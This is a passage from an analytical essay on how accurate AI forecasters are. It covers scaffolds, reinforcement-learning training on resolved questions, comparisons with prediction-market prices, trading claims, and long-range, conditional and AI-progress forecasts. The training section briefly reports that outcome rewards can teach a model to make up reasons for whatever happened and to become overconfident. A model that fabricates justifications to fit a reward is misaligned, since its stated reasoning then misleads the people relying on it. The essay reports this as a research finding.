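Later evidence on scaffolds is mixed. Murphy's scaffold makes the model keep a running summary of its probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. On ForecastBench's Brier Index, where higher is better, this summary added 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.4, which scored highest of the three without the summary, the change was −0.4, which could be luck. For both Gemini models, the summary also made repeated forecasts of market questions much more alike, leaving less scatter for averaging to remove. The gains from scaffolds and averaging therefore can't simply be added together.

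On ForecastBench in January 2026, Cassi's elaborate pipeline tied with xAI's simple set-up. Cassi was using o3 and GPT-5, while xAI had an early version of a newer model, so the pipeline may have made up for the older models. But Bastani and colleagues report that comparing its forecasts with market prices improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. Scores on ForecastBench have been improving by 0.016 a year, so that step was equivalent to about seven months of progress. Cassi would have been clearly behind without the market comparison, which can't help on questions that have no market.

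Nine months of model progress was a reasonable estimate of what the best scaffolds added in fall 2025, but nobody seems to have repeated the calculation with models from late 2026. The estimate is probably too high for those older scaffolds now, because newer models do more of the searching and checking themselves. A new scaffold could still add as much to a new model. The figure would also shrink if models began to improve faster, because they would then gain the same number of points in fewer months.

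### Training on what happened

Most leading systems use general-purpose models not trained specifically to forecast. The alternative is to train a model to forecast through reinforcement learning. Researchers give the model a resolved question and articles from before its outcome, and the model makes several attempts, each with its own reasoning and probability. The researchers compare each attempt's Brier score with the average across attempts, then adjust the model so that reasoning like that in the better attempts becomes more likely. They repeat this for thousands of questions.

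Suppose the event happened and the model made four attempts:

| Forecast | Brier score | Compared with the average of 0.21 | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.20 better | Much more likely |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.12 better | More likely |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.04 worse | Slightly less likely |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.28 worse | Much less likely |

Unlike a right answer in maths, a right forecast may not earn the best score. If the true probability was 70%, the second attempt was perfect, but training favours the first, which said 90%, because the event happened. The same thing will happen on 70% of questions like this one. On the other 30%, the event doesn't happen and the 90% forecast scores worse, at 0.81 against 0.49. The 70% forecast is better by 0.04 on average, but by the formula used earlier for comparing forecasters, it would take about 165 such questions to detect that reliably.

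Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured how much the randomness of outcomes slows learning. Levy took school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained one small model on the correct answers. Another was trained on random results of either 0 or 100, with the correct answer setting the percentage chance of 100. For example, if the correct answer was 60, the result had a 60% chance of being 100 and a 40% chance of being 0. After 512 problems, the first model got about 75% of answers right and the second about 65%, which was no better than a model that had learned only how to format its answers. When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real events, they ended up answering 50% to everything.

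Levy's results were probably worse than they needed to be because of a common training method that divides each attempt's advantage by the spread of scores in its group. If a model's forecasts are all near 90% and the event happens, their scores barely differ, and dividing by the spread magnifies those small differences. If the event doesn't happen, the scores differ much more, and the division reduces their effect on training. The model therefore learns too much from its successes and becomes overconfident. Levy regretted this choice in a note added in October 2026. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with and without the division. Leaving it out improved calibration but made no clear difference to how often the model's top choice was right.

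Training on outcomes does work with more questions and better methods. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved the Brier score of a model with 32 billion parameters by 27% and halved its calibration error. The model then beat one from the same family that was seven times larger but without this training. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. On the 100-point scale that Aitchison and colleagues used, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's, and then stopped improving. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training added only 3 points.

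Ye and colleagues let the model search during training, so it could learn to find evidence as well as weigh it. They also had it forecast each event on several dates, which gave it more practice from each outcome. On questions from March to May 2026, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6's. These scores use Brier's original scale, and many of the questions had more than two possible answers. Forecasting on several dates helped most with events more than two weeks away.

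To find out what the model had learned, the researchers gave other models the articles collected before and after training. The articles found after training improved those models' scores by 0.011 or 0.012. But when the trained and untrained versions read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. So most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities. Some of that was better calibration, where gains run out, but the trained model also seemed to make better use of what it read.

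Other sources of training data also have limits. Levy got better results by rewarding models for matching Polymarket prices, which are much less noisy than single outcomes. A model trained this way learns the market's mistakes too, so it is unlikely to become more accurate than the market. Software can write thousands of questions from news stories, but *Curating the Future* reports that training directly on them made a model worse until the researchers selected them carefully. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for one outcome can teach it to make up reasons for whatever happened.

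### Which gains are likely to last

The effects in the table come from different tests, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Source of improvement | Measured effect | Is it running out? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting calibration | 0.006 Brier points (AIA Forecaster) | Yes, newer models need less of it |
| Averaging similar forecasts | 0.004 Brier points (AIA Forecaster) | Yes, mostly within about five forecasts |
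| Scaffolds | 5 to 11 Metaculus points (fall 2025) | Partly, as models take over their work |
| News search | 0.009 Brier points (AIA Forecaster) | Not yet, but public information is limited |
| Training on outcomes | 7 points on a 100-point scale (Mantic) | Mantic's run levelled off, but there seem to be no published results for the strongest models |
| Stronger models | About 0.9 Metaculus points a month | No clear sign yet |

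Calibration and averaging together improved the AIA Forecaster's accuracy by more than its lead over superforecasters. Systems like it can't repeat those gains, so further progress will have to come mainly from better models and better information, and each may depend on the other. Levy trained models of three sizes on short news summaries, and all three predicted market prices about equally well, which suggests that the summaries were limiting them. When Levy supplied longer summaries, the small trained models improved somewhat, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, improved significantly more. A stronger model may therefore perform no better than a weak one until it has more information, and AI accuracy could level off for lack of information even while models keep improving.

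## Whether AI can improve on market prices

If AI forecasters keep getting more accurate, they should find mistakes in the prices of large prediction markets more often. Those prices are a demanding benchmark, because anyone who finds a mistake can make money by correcting it. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if a government falls by June. A trader with good reason to think the chance is 50% expects to make 10 cents per contract. Purchases by that trader, and by anyone else who has noticed the same thing, push the price up until it reflects what they all know.

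A price can still stay wrong for a long time. If fees and the gap between buying and selling prices come to 3 cents, nobody profits from correcting a 2-cent mistake. Traders may also leave a mistake alone because correcting it would tie up their money for too long. Suppose a contract trades at 3 cents, but the event has only a 1% chance of happening within the year. Betting against it ties up 97 cents for a year to earn 2 cents on average, which may be less than a savings account pays. Many other markets have too little money in them to attract skilled traders. An AI that beats a market price has therefore removed some avoidable error, but one that only matches the price may still be well short of the limit on accuracy.

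The simplest measure of an edge subtracts the forecaster's Brier score from the price's score on the same questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, call this the Alpha Score. If the price is 60%, the forecaster says 80% and the event happens, the score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Copying the price always scores zero. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that if forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 points, it takes about 350 questions to detect an edge of 0.02 and about 1,400 to detect one of 0.01. Even an edge of 0.02 is ambitious, because a forecaster who differs from the price by 15 points and gives the true probability every time gains only 0.15², or 0.0225, on average. Foresight Arena is an open contest on Polymarket questions, but the results in its April 2026 paper come from a simulation that uses real models' names as placeholders, so they aren't evidence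 about actual AI systems.

### What copying the price would score

ForecastBench has much more data. In August 2026 Dominus used 423,396 of its resolved forecasts to check whether anyone had beaten the market price on its market questions. For each of 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved questions, Dominus averaged the difference between the forecaster's Brier score and the price's. To see how far luck could have moved that average, Dominus redrew each forecaster's questions at random 2,000 times, repeating some and leaving out others.

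Before correcting for the number of tests, 437 forecasters clearly did worse than the market. Two of the other 90 appeared to beat it, about as many as luck would produce if none of the 90 had a real edge. After the correction, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median appeared to beat the market price, by 0.022 and 0.017 respectively. Dominus argues that the uncorrected test is fair for them because other people had already singled them out. That argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out for a high score probably earned on many of the same questions.

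Dominus also calculated that a forecaster who simply repeated the price in the prompt would score 70.9 on the Brier Index (higher is better). Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, but three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored 70.9 or lower. ForecastBench runs its own models both with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying the price exactly.

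The test is hard because it compares forecasts with a newer market price than the one in the prompt. The prompt's price was ten days old by the time forecasts were due, and its Brier score was 0.084, against 0.077 for the price on the due date. A forecaster could improve slightly on the older price and still count as losing to the market. About half the questions also had prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, which left little to correct. The superforecasters' result depends on only 57 questions.

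A forecaster can be less accurate than the market price and still know something the price doesn't reflect. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) tested for this by predicting outcomes from the price alone, then adding a model's forecast to see whether the predictions improved. Over 25 ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and May 2026, the average improvement was equivalent to raising the probability assigned to the actual outcome from 50% to 50.05%. Newer models added no more than older ones. In the one round with superforecasters, adding an individual superforecaster's forecast was equivalent to raising that probability from 50% to about 55%.

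The contrast may exaggerate the human advantage. The superforecasters' figure comes from 56 questions, and the data are consistent with a much smaller gap. Most of the AI forecasts came from general-purpose models with simple prompts. Systems from outside teams, which often did their own research, seemed to add a little more, though that result nearly disappeared without their best round. Vaticinus builds forecasting systems, so it has some interest in showing that ordinary models fall short.

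### What the models miss

Markets have an advantage over a model that can't see recent news. To remove it, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared each model with prices on the play-money market Manifold from the date the model's training data ended. The models' Brier scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) gave models recent news and tried to find out why they still lost to the market. From 14 September 2026, they recorded search results every two days for 150 open questions on Polymarket and Kalshi. They excluded markets priced below 10% or above 90%, which left more room for disagreement than on ForecastBench. After the events, several models forecast from the same recorded pages without seeing the market price. The best ranked model, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 0.217, worse than the market's 0.176. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released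 after the questions had resolved, scored 0.208.

The models were within 0.004 of the market on standard sports bets. Nearly all the gap came from other questions, such as album sales, review scores and awards. The average of the four main models was as well calibrated as the market, but its discrimination was about half as good.

Tao and colleagues had an AI judge examine the cases where models did much worse than the market price. The judge attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had missed as to information they had misread. In one case, every search service returned forecasts of at most 46,000 first-week sales for an album, while the market price implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. Traders probably had sales or streaming data that ordinary web searches didn't find. An example of misreading was a question about whether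 more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All the models found that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, but three of them still put the chance at 43% or higher, while the market price implied 6%.

These models were mostly fast, inexpensive ones, and they couldn't choose their own searches, so the best AI forecasters would probably do better. Better searching could close much of the gap between AI and the market without any new insight into world events, but closing the whole gap would only make AI as accurate as the market.

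### A tie with the bookmakers

AI has come closest to market prices in sport. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 soccer World Cup. It compared forecasts made about two hours before kick-off with the final odds from around 24 bookmakers, after removing the bookmakers' profit margin. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Brier score of 0.497 and the bookmakers 0.498. The other six models scored between 0.500 and 0.529. These scores use Brier's original scale, on which a forecast of one-third each for a home win, a draw and an away win scores 0.667.

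Gemini's lead of 0.001 is far too small to distinguish from luck. The 95% interval runs from −0.006 to 0.008, so detecting a true lead of 0.001 would take about 10,000 matches, or roughly a hundred World Cups. Tying with the betting market is also less impressive than it sounds, since even a one-line formula came close in the 2010 football study.

The models may also have used bookmakers' odds. Those with web search mentioned odds or markets in their explanations 60 percentage points more often than those without it. An explanation doesn't prove what caused a forecast, but a model that starts from the odds and changes them slightly will nearly match them. The models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943 with each other, and averaging all seven models improved on the typical one by only 0.005. Before the tournament, every version of every model picked Portugal to win its group,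 but Colombia won it.

### How a weaker forecaster can improve a price

An AI that is less accurate than the market can still make the market's forecast better, as long as it makes different mistakes. Let m be the typical error in the price, a the typical error in the AI's forecast and r the correlation between their errors. Errors here are distances from the true probability, and neither forecast is consistently too high or too low. The best weight to put on the AI is

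(m² − r × m × a) / (m² + a² − 2 × r × m × a)

Suppose the market is typically off by 0.08, the AI by 0.10, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The AI's weight in the blend is then 0.0040/0.0116, or about 34%. The blend's squared error is 0.0050, compared with 0.0100 for the AI and 0.0064 for the market price, so blending reduces the price's squared error by 22%. The table shows how quickly this benefit shrinks as the errors become more correlated.

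| Error correlation r | Best weight on the AI | Squared error of the blend | Improvement on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 0.0039 | 39% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 0.0050 | 22% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 0.0060 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0.0064 | None |

Results from real markets are mixed. The blend that Alur and colleagues tested improved on prices, as did one in *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) for markets about which words executives would say on earnings calls. In ForecastGym, however, a blend weighted towards the market did slightly worse than the price alone. These tests are too small to settle whether blending helps. In the example above, the blend lowers the Brier score by only 0.0014. If the events were close to coin-flips, reliably detecting that improvement would take about 5,700 questions.

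By the same arithmetic, a trader shouldn't count the whole gap between an AI's forecast and the market price as expected profit. If the price is 60% and the AI's forecast is 75%, a blend with 34% of the weight on the AI gives about 65%. The expected profit is then about 5 cents a contract, not 15, and costs of 3 cents would take most of it. Tao and colleagues tested a rule that bet on the AI's side whenever its forecast differed from the price by more than 5 points. The rule lost money with every model when it sold at the next update, usually two days later, because prices tended to move away from the model's forecast.

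### What trading profits show

Some AI companies say they have made large trading profits. A founder of Preseen, whose bot came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another company, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander, who reported both claims on Astral Codex Ten, believes them but gives no trading records.

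If the Kalshi figures are right, luck alone is an unlikely explanation. When prices are fair, no betting strategy has more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. Kalshi has enough users that a few might manage it by luck, and $35 losses generally go unreported. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if one of those few ran an AI forecasting company.

Even so, the profit doesn't require forecasts much better than the market's. Suppose an AI keeps finding bets priced at 50% that have a 55% chance of winning, and stakes a tenth of its money on each. Ignoring fees and limits on the size of bets, it would typically get from $35 to $2 million in about 2,200 bets, or ten a day for seven months. Its Brier score on those questions would be only 0.0025 better than the market's. Alexander notes that AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week, more than any human could research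 properly.

A trader also chooses which markets to bet on. An AI might agree with 95% of prices and make its fortune from the rest, some of which may just be slow to react to news. The claimed profits are therefore compatible with Dominus's result, which covers every market question a forecaster was given. They suggest that some Kalshi prices could have been more accurate, but not that AI could improve on the average price by much. The founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar systems were now competing for what was left.

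FutureSearch's claim is harder to assess because Alexander doesn't give the period or the number of trades, and he concedes that the gain could be luck. A general rise in share prices shouldn't explain the gain, though, because the portfolio is market-neutral, meaning that it balances bets on some shares rising against bets on others falling.

Good results in tests of other AI traders can easily be mistaken for skill. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice account that returned 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 14.4%. The system was designed around language models, but the account had been running on fixed fallback rules instead, so its return isn't evidence that AI can forecast.

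In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six models trade US stocks over three periods, in 91 runs. In the typical run, 78% of the return came from holding shares in general or popular types of share, such as those of fast-growing companies. No run showed a statistically significant gain from picking individual shares. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

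Wang also shows how a test can produce a profit that nobody could have made. A simple rule that traded on company news seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date. It lost 0.07% per trade when the test used the actual publication times, because many of the headlines had come out after the market closed. Results can also be misleading if a model remembers what happened. Without being given any data, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked share movements from 2022, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements.

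Live trading avoids those two problems, and general-purpose models have done badly at it. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January to March 2026. Each model lost between 16% and 30.8% of its money. On Polymarket, where they started a month later, the average loss was 1.1%. One Grok model won 71.4% of its settled bets there, but a high win rate doesn't guarantee a profit, since a trader who pays 80 cents per contract must win 80% of the time to break even. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) found no sign that two large groups of AI agents could predict which way cryptocurrency prices would move.

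An accurate forecaster can still lose money by betting too much or trading too often, so losses like these don't show that a model forecasts badly. But they make it unlikely that any good language model can beat the markets without a carefully designed system around it. Preseen and FutureSearch may have built such systems, but outsiders would need a complete record of their trades, including the failed accounts, to know how much of their profit came from better forecasts.

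### When many AI systems trade

Successful AI traders make their advantage harder to measure, because their bets add their information to the price. Suppose AI traders in the blending example move the price all the way to the best blend. The price's squared error falls from 0.0064 to 0.0050, while the AI's stays at 0.0100. The AI now looks further behind the market, although its forecasts haven't changed. A new blend would put no weight on the AI, because the price already includes all the useful information in its forecasts.

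This may partly explain why Vaticinus found that newer models added no more than older ones. By 2026, other AI systems had probably helped to set the prices that the newer models had to improve on. The effect is likely to be largest in busy markets. In a small market, an AI that spends $8 on research and finds a 2-cent mistake in a 50-cent contract must bet $200 to cover the cost, and other traders may not take the other side of a bet that large. Cheaper AI would make more of these mistakes worth correcting.

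AI trading could also make some prices worse. If most systems make the same mistaken forecast, as the models did about Portugal, their combined bets could push the price towards it. People who disagree could profit by betting the other way, but only if they have enough money and confidence.

Once AI does much of the trading, researchers will therefore learn little from a tie between AI and the market about how close either is to the limit. A better test would be whether market prices become more accurate from year to year. Researchers could track this by measuring how much more accurate the market is than an unchanging AI model, though the model's ageing training data would cause the same problem as in comparisons with superforecasters.

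## Whether the skill extends to long-range, conditional and AI questions

AI systems tie with the best human forecasters on questions that mostly resolve within months. People also want to know which countries will have nuclear weapons in 25 years, whether a new policy would cause a recession, and how soon AI will be able to do most jobs. Accuracy on questions like these could level off sooner, because chance events have more time to affect the outcome, but it could also have more room to improve, because hardly anyone gets to practise on them.

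### Five, ten and twenty-five years ahead

Tetlock's first large study of experts, published as a book in 2005, mostly asked about events one to five years away. According to *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), accuracy fell the further away the events were, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the subject. Experts were hardly more accurate than people from other fields, and they struggled to beat simple base rates when predicting changes of leader, policy or economic conditions. The book had no data on forecasts beyond five years, and it didn't show that experts do no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees, though critics often cite it as proof of that.

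A few participants had also answered questions about the next 10 and 25 years, which became possible to score in 2022. In 1988 and 1997, they estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. They spent about a minute on each country.

The table compares their Brier scores with those of a baseline whose forecast was always the true frequency of change. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so the baseline is hard to beat. The last column shows how much of the baseline's error the specialists eliminated, but these figures are very approximate because the scores are rounded.

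| Subject | Years ahead | Baseline | Non-specialists | Specialists | Error eliminated by specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0% |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 67% |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 33% |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 36% |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 12% |

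The specialists were good at telling which countries would change nuclear status over 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to the rest. Their error was more than twice as large over 25 years as over five, but that doesn't mean they were less skilled at the longer range. Almost no country changed status within five years, so anyone who said "probably not" scored well. That answer was wrong more often over 25 years, because more countries changed status.

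On border questions, specialists did no better than other forecasters, and both groups lost most of their advantage over the baseline when forecasting 25 years ahead. A follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a change that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 50%. Specialists scored 97% on the 25-year nuclear questions, while the best score on the easiest border questions, which looked five years ahead, was 86%.

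The likely reason is that a bomb takes years of visible work, and only a few countries have both the means and a strong motive. Forecasters have no similar list of signs to check for when a region will break away. Tetlock and colleagues quote a specialist who wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

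Population also changes slowly. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, which was about 3% too high. Most people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

The nuclear result is encouraging but fragile. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of success, only 15 of the participants were nuclear specialists, and all the successes came from three countries. One different event could also have changed the ranking. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the others at 13%. If such a war had broken out, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 over the 10-year and 25-year questions about nuclear war, compared with 0.73 for the others.

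Some of the error at 25 years was removable. Averaging several people's forecasts helped more at 25 years than at 5 or 10, which suggests that individual long-range forecasts contain a lot of noise. People also have trouble extending a risk over time. A constant 20% chance every five years means a 67% chance over 25 years (1 − 0.8⁵), but most people who started with a forecast of 10% or more raised it by less than this formula implies.

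That isn't always a mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks a country is equally likely to have no interest in a bomb or to have a 40% chance of getting one every five years. The chance is again 20% for the first five years, but only 46% over 25. Forecasters who are unsure how large a risk is should raise their probabilities more slowly over longer periods than the simple formula does.

### AI at longer distances

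AI forecasters are too new to have a ten-year record, so the best evidence on how well they forecast far ahead comes from simulated worlds. *ForecastBench-Sim* uses Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which rival peoples build cities, develop technology and fight wars. Models read a report on a game after 60 turns and forecast what will happen up to 210 turns later. They can't look anything up, and their forecasts can be scored as soon as the computer finishes the game.

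Nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 at 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 and 0.264 at 210. The last two scores are worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, so part of the models' error at those distances was avoidable. Much of it came from overconfidence. At the longest distances, about half the treasuries fell below levels that the models had given them only a 10% chance of falling below. The models tended to assume that a civilisation's steady growth would continue and to underestimate the chance of a collapse.

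Stronger models tended to forecast better even 210 turns ahead, which would not be expected if chance decided everything at that range. The correlation between a model's general ability and its accuracy was 0.63 at 30 turns, 0.29 at 150 and 0.56 at 210. With only 31 models, the dip at 150 could be luck. The results suggest that AI has more room to improve at long range than at short range, at least in this game, which is much simpler than the real world because its rules are fixed and its opponents follow a script.

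### What happens if, and what happens because

A conditional forecast estimates the chance of one event if another happens, while a causal forecast estimates how much difference the other event makes. In Alexander's example, someone who asks whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win usually wants to know whether electing them would harm it. But voters may elect the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it may stay bad whoever wins.

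Here is a made-up case in which the election has no effect on the economy at all:

| Economy before the election | Chance of this | Chance that Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy afterwards, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Strong | 50% | 40% | 20% |

Democrats win 60% of the time, and two-thirds of those wins come in a weak economy. The chance of a bad economy is about 47% after a Democratic win and 30% after a loss. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a voter would be wrong to blame Democrats for any of the 17-point gap. To find the causal effect, a forecaster has to compare wins with losses separately in weak and strong economies, where the difference is zero.

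The experts Alexander consulted suggest that AI could do this for many background conditions at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The forecaster would still have to choose the right conditions. For example, comparing only futures with the same tax rates would hide any effect the winner has through taxes.

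FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes a narrower approach, in which the company offers causal forecasts only when one person makes the decision, the AI has the full context, and the decision is soon and hard to reverse. Having the full context removes the misleading link in the election example, because a choice reveals nothing new about the world if the AI already has all the information behind it. But these conditions also exclude elections and most laws.

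Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in late 2025 and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition meant. He gives no scores, and the institute doesn't seem to have published any. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement and think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. If they are right, AI has room to improve at least to that level. A new test should produce results in early 2027.

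Skill is harder to measure on conditional questions, because a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. Detecting a lead of 0.01 Brier points takes about 800 ordinary questions, so it would take about 4,000 conditional questions if each condition had a 20% chance of coming true. Causal forecasts are even harder to score, since nobody can see, for example, how the economy would have done under the party that lost the election.

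In Freeciv, researchers can see what happens both with and without a change. They copy a saved game, change one thing, let the computer play on and score the forecasts against the result. Alexander describes this as the institute's plan for measuring causal forecasts, and *ForecastBench-Sim* includes two early trials. One switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and the other added 500 gold to its treasury.

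Telling models about the change improved the forecasts of all nine, by between 0.01 and 0.06. In a further check, however, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did much worse when told about the switch to a republic. Its Brier score was 0.360, compared with 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing. Conditional wording by itself evidently didn't confuse the model. It more likely got the direction of the change's effects roughly right but badly misjudged their size. These are small demonstrations, and skill at predicting the effects of a republic in Freeciv may not carry over to real governments.

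### Forecasting AI itself

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about threats to humanity, including some about AI's progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
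|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

They weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The same people expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024.

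Later forecasts about mathematics missed by even more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. (The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven famous problems.) Todd had guessed that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard maths test, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI scored 94% by September.

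According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. International Business Times' *Claude May Have Solved A 167-Year Math Mystery* (2026) describes a November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, found with the help of Claude.

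The rules of the prize may partly explain such low forecasts. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, and 20% by 2030. Many of those with low forecasts pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. Others argued, wrongly, that current AI couldn't produce the deep new ideas such problems need.

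### Whether a few surprises prove much

Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think forecasters have a special problem with AI. Good forecasters should sometimes be surprised, since one in 20 of the events they give a 5% chance should happen. Several surprises can also have the same cause. If language models improve faster than expected, forecasters will be wrong about every maths test at once.

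In the 2022 tournament, if the four outcomes in the table had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, which would be strong evidence against their forecasts. But if the pace of AI progress decided all four together, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four probabilities. That would still be a bad miss, but the four outcomes would count as a single miss.

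People who collect failed forecasts also tend to leave out the successful ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year's benchmarks were mostly close, although forecasters underestimated the top AI score on one test of hacking skill by 20 points. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth so far.

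Some forecasts have predicted faster AI progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, described AI taking over AI research within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extending the trend on a well-known benchmark gave task lengths 33 to 41 times as long as those AI could reliably handle in the companies' own work.

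As the counter-view holds, the evidence amounts to far fewer independent mistakes than the lists suggest, but this doesn't explain why forecasters kept underestimating AI's abilities in maths. A shared cause can explain the errors in a batch of forecasts from 2022, but the forecasters of 2025 and 2026 had seen those results and still underestimated the pace of progress. In the 2022 tournament, experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to what AI achieved, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. Superforecasters therefore probably made avoidable errors on AI questions, unless the experts were just optimists whose forecasts happened to cover a period of fast progress.

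Extending the current trend might have removed some of this error. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a formula that did so, and even their combined forecasts didn't clearly beat it. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI often succeeded by assuming that straight-line trends would continue. The same method has done much worse on politics and the economy, which Nardo expects to increasingly shape AI's future. Forecasts about AI laws may have less room to improve than forecasts about AI test scores.

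### Slow feedback

In July, Astral Codex Ten described an experiment in which Alexander asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave a 7% chance and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake, and nobody will know until 2040. The same two systems gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. Alexander didn't believe them, but he had no record of similar forecasts to help him judge whether he should.

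Training on outcomes has improved AI on short-range questions, but it needs thousands of resolved examples, and a 25-year question written today won't resolve until 2051. Old questions are hard to use instead because today's models were trained on text that describes how the past 25 years turned out. Few old questions are suitable, too. Open Philanthropy found that many historical forecasts were too vague to score or couldn't be checked because the data no longer existed.

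Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 have resolved. Forecasters' accuracy on those had almost no correlation with their views about the risks by 2100, so knowing who did well on the early questions doesn't help to settle who is right about the later ones. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

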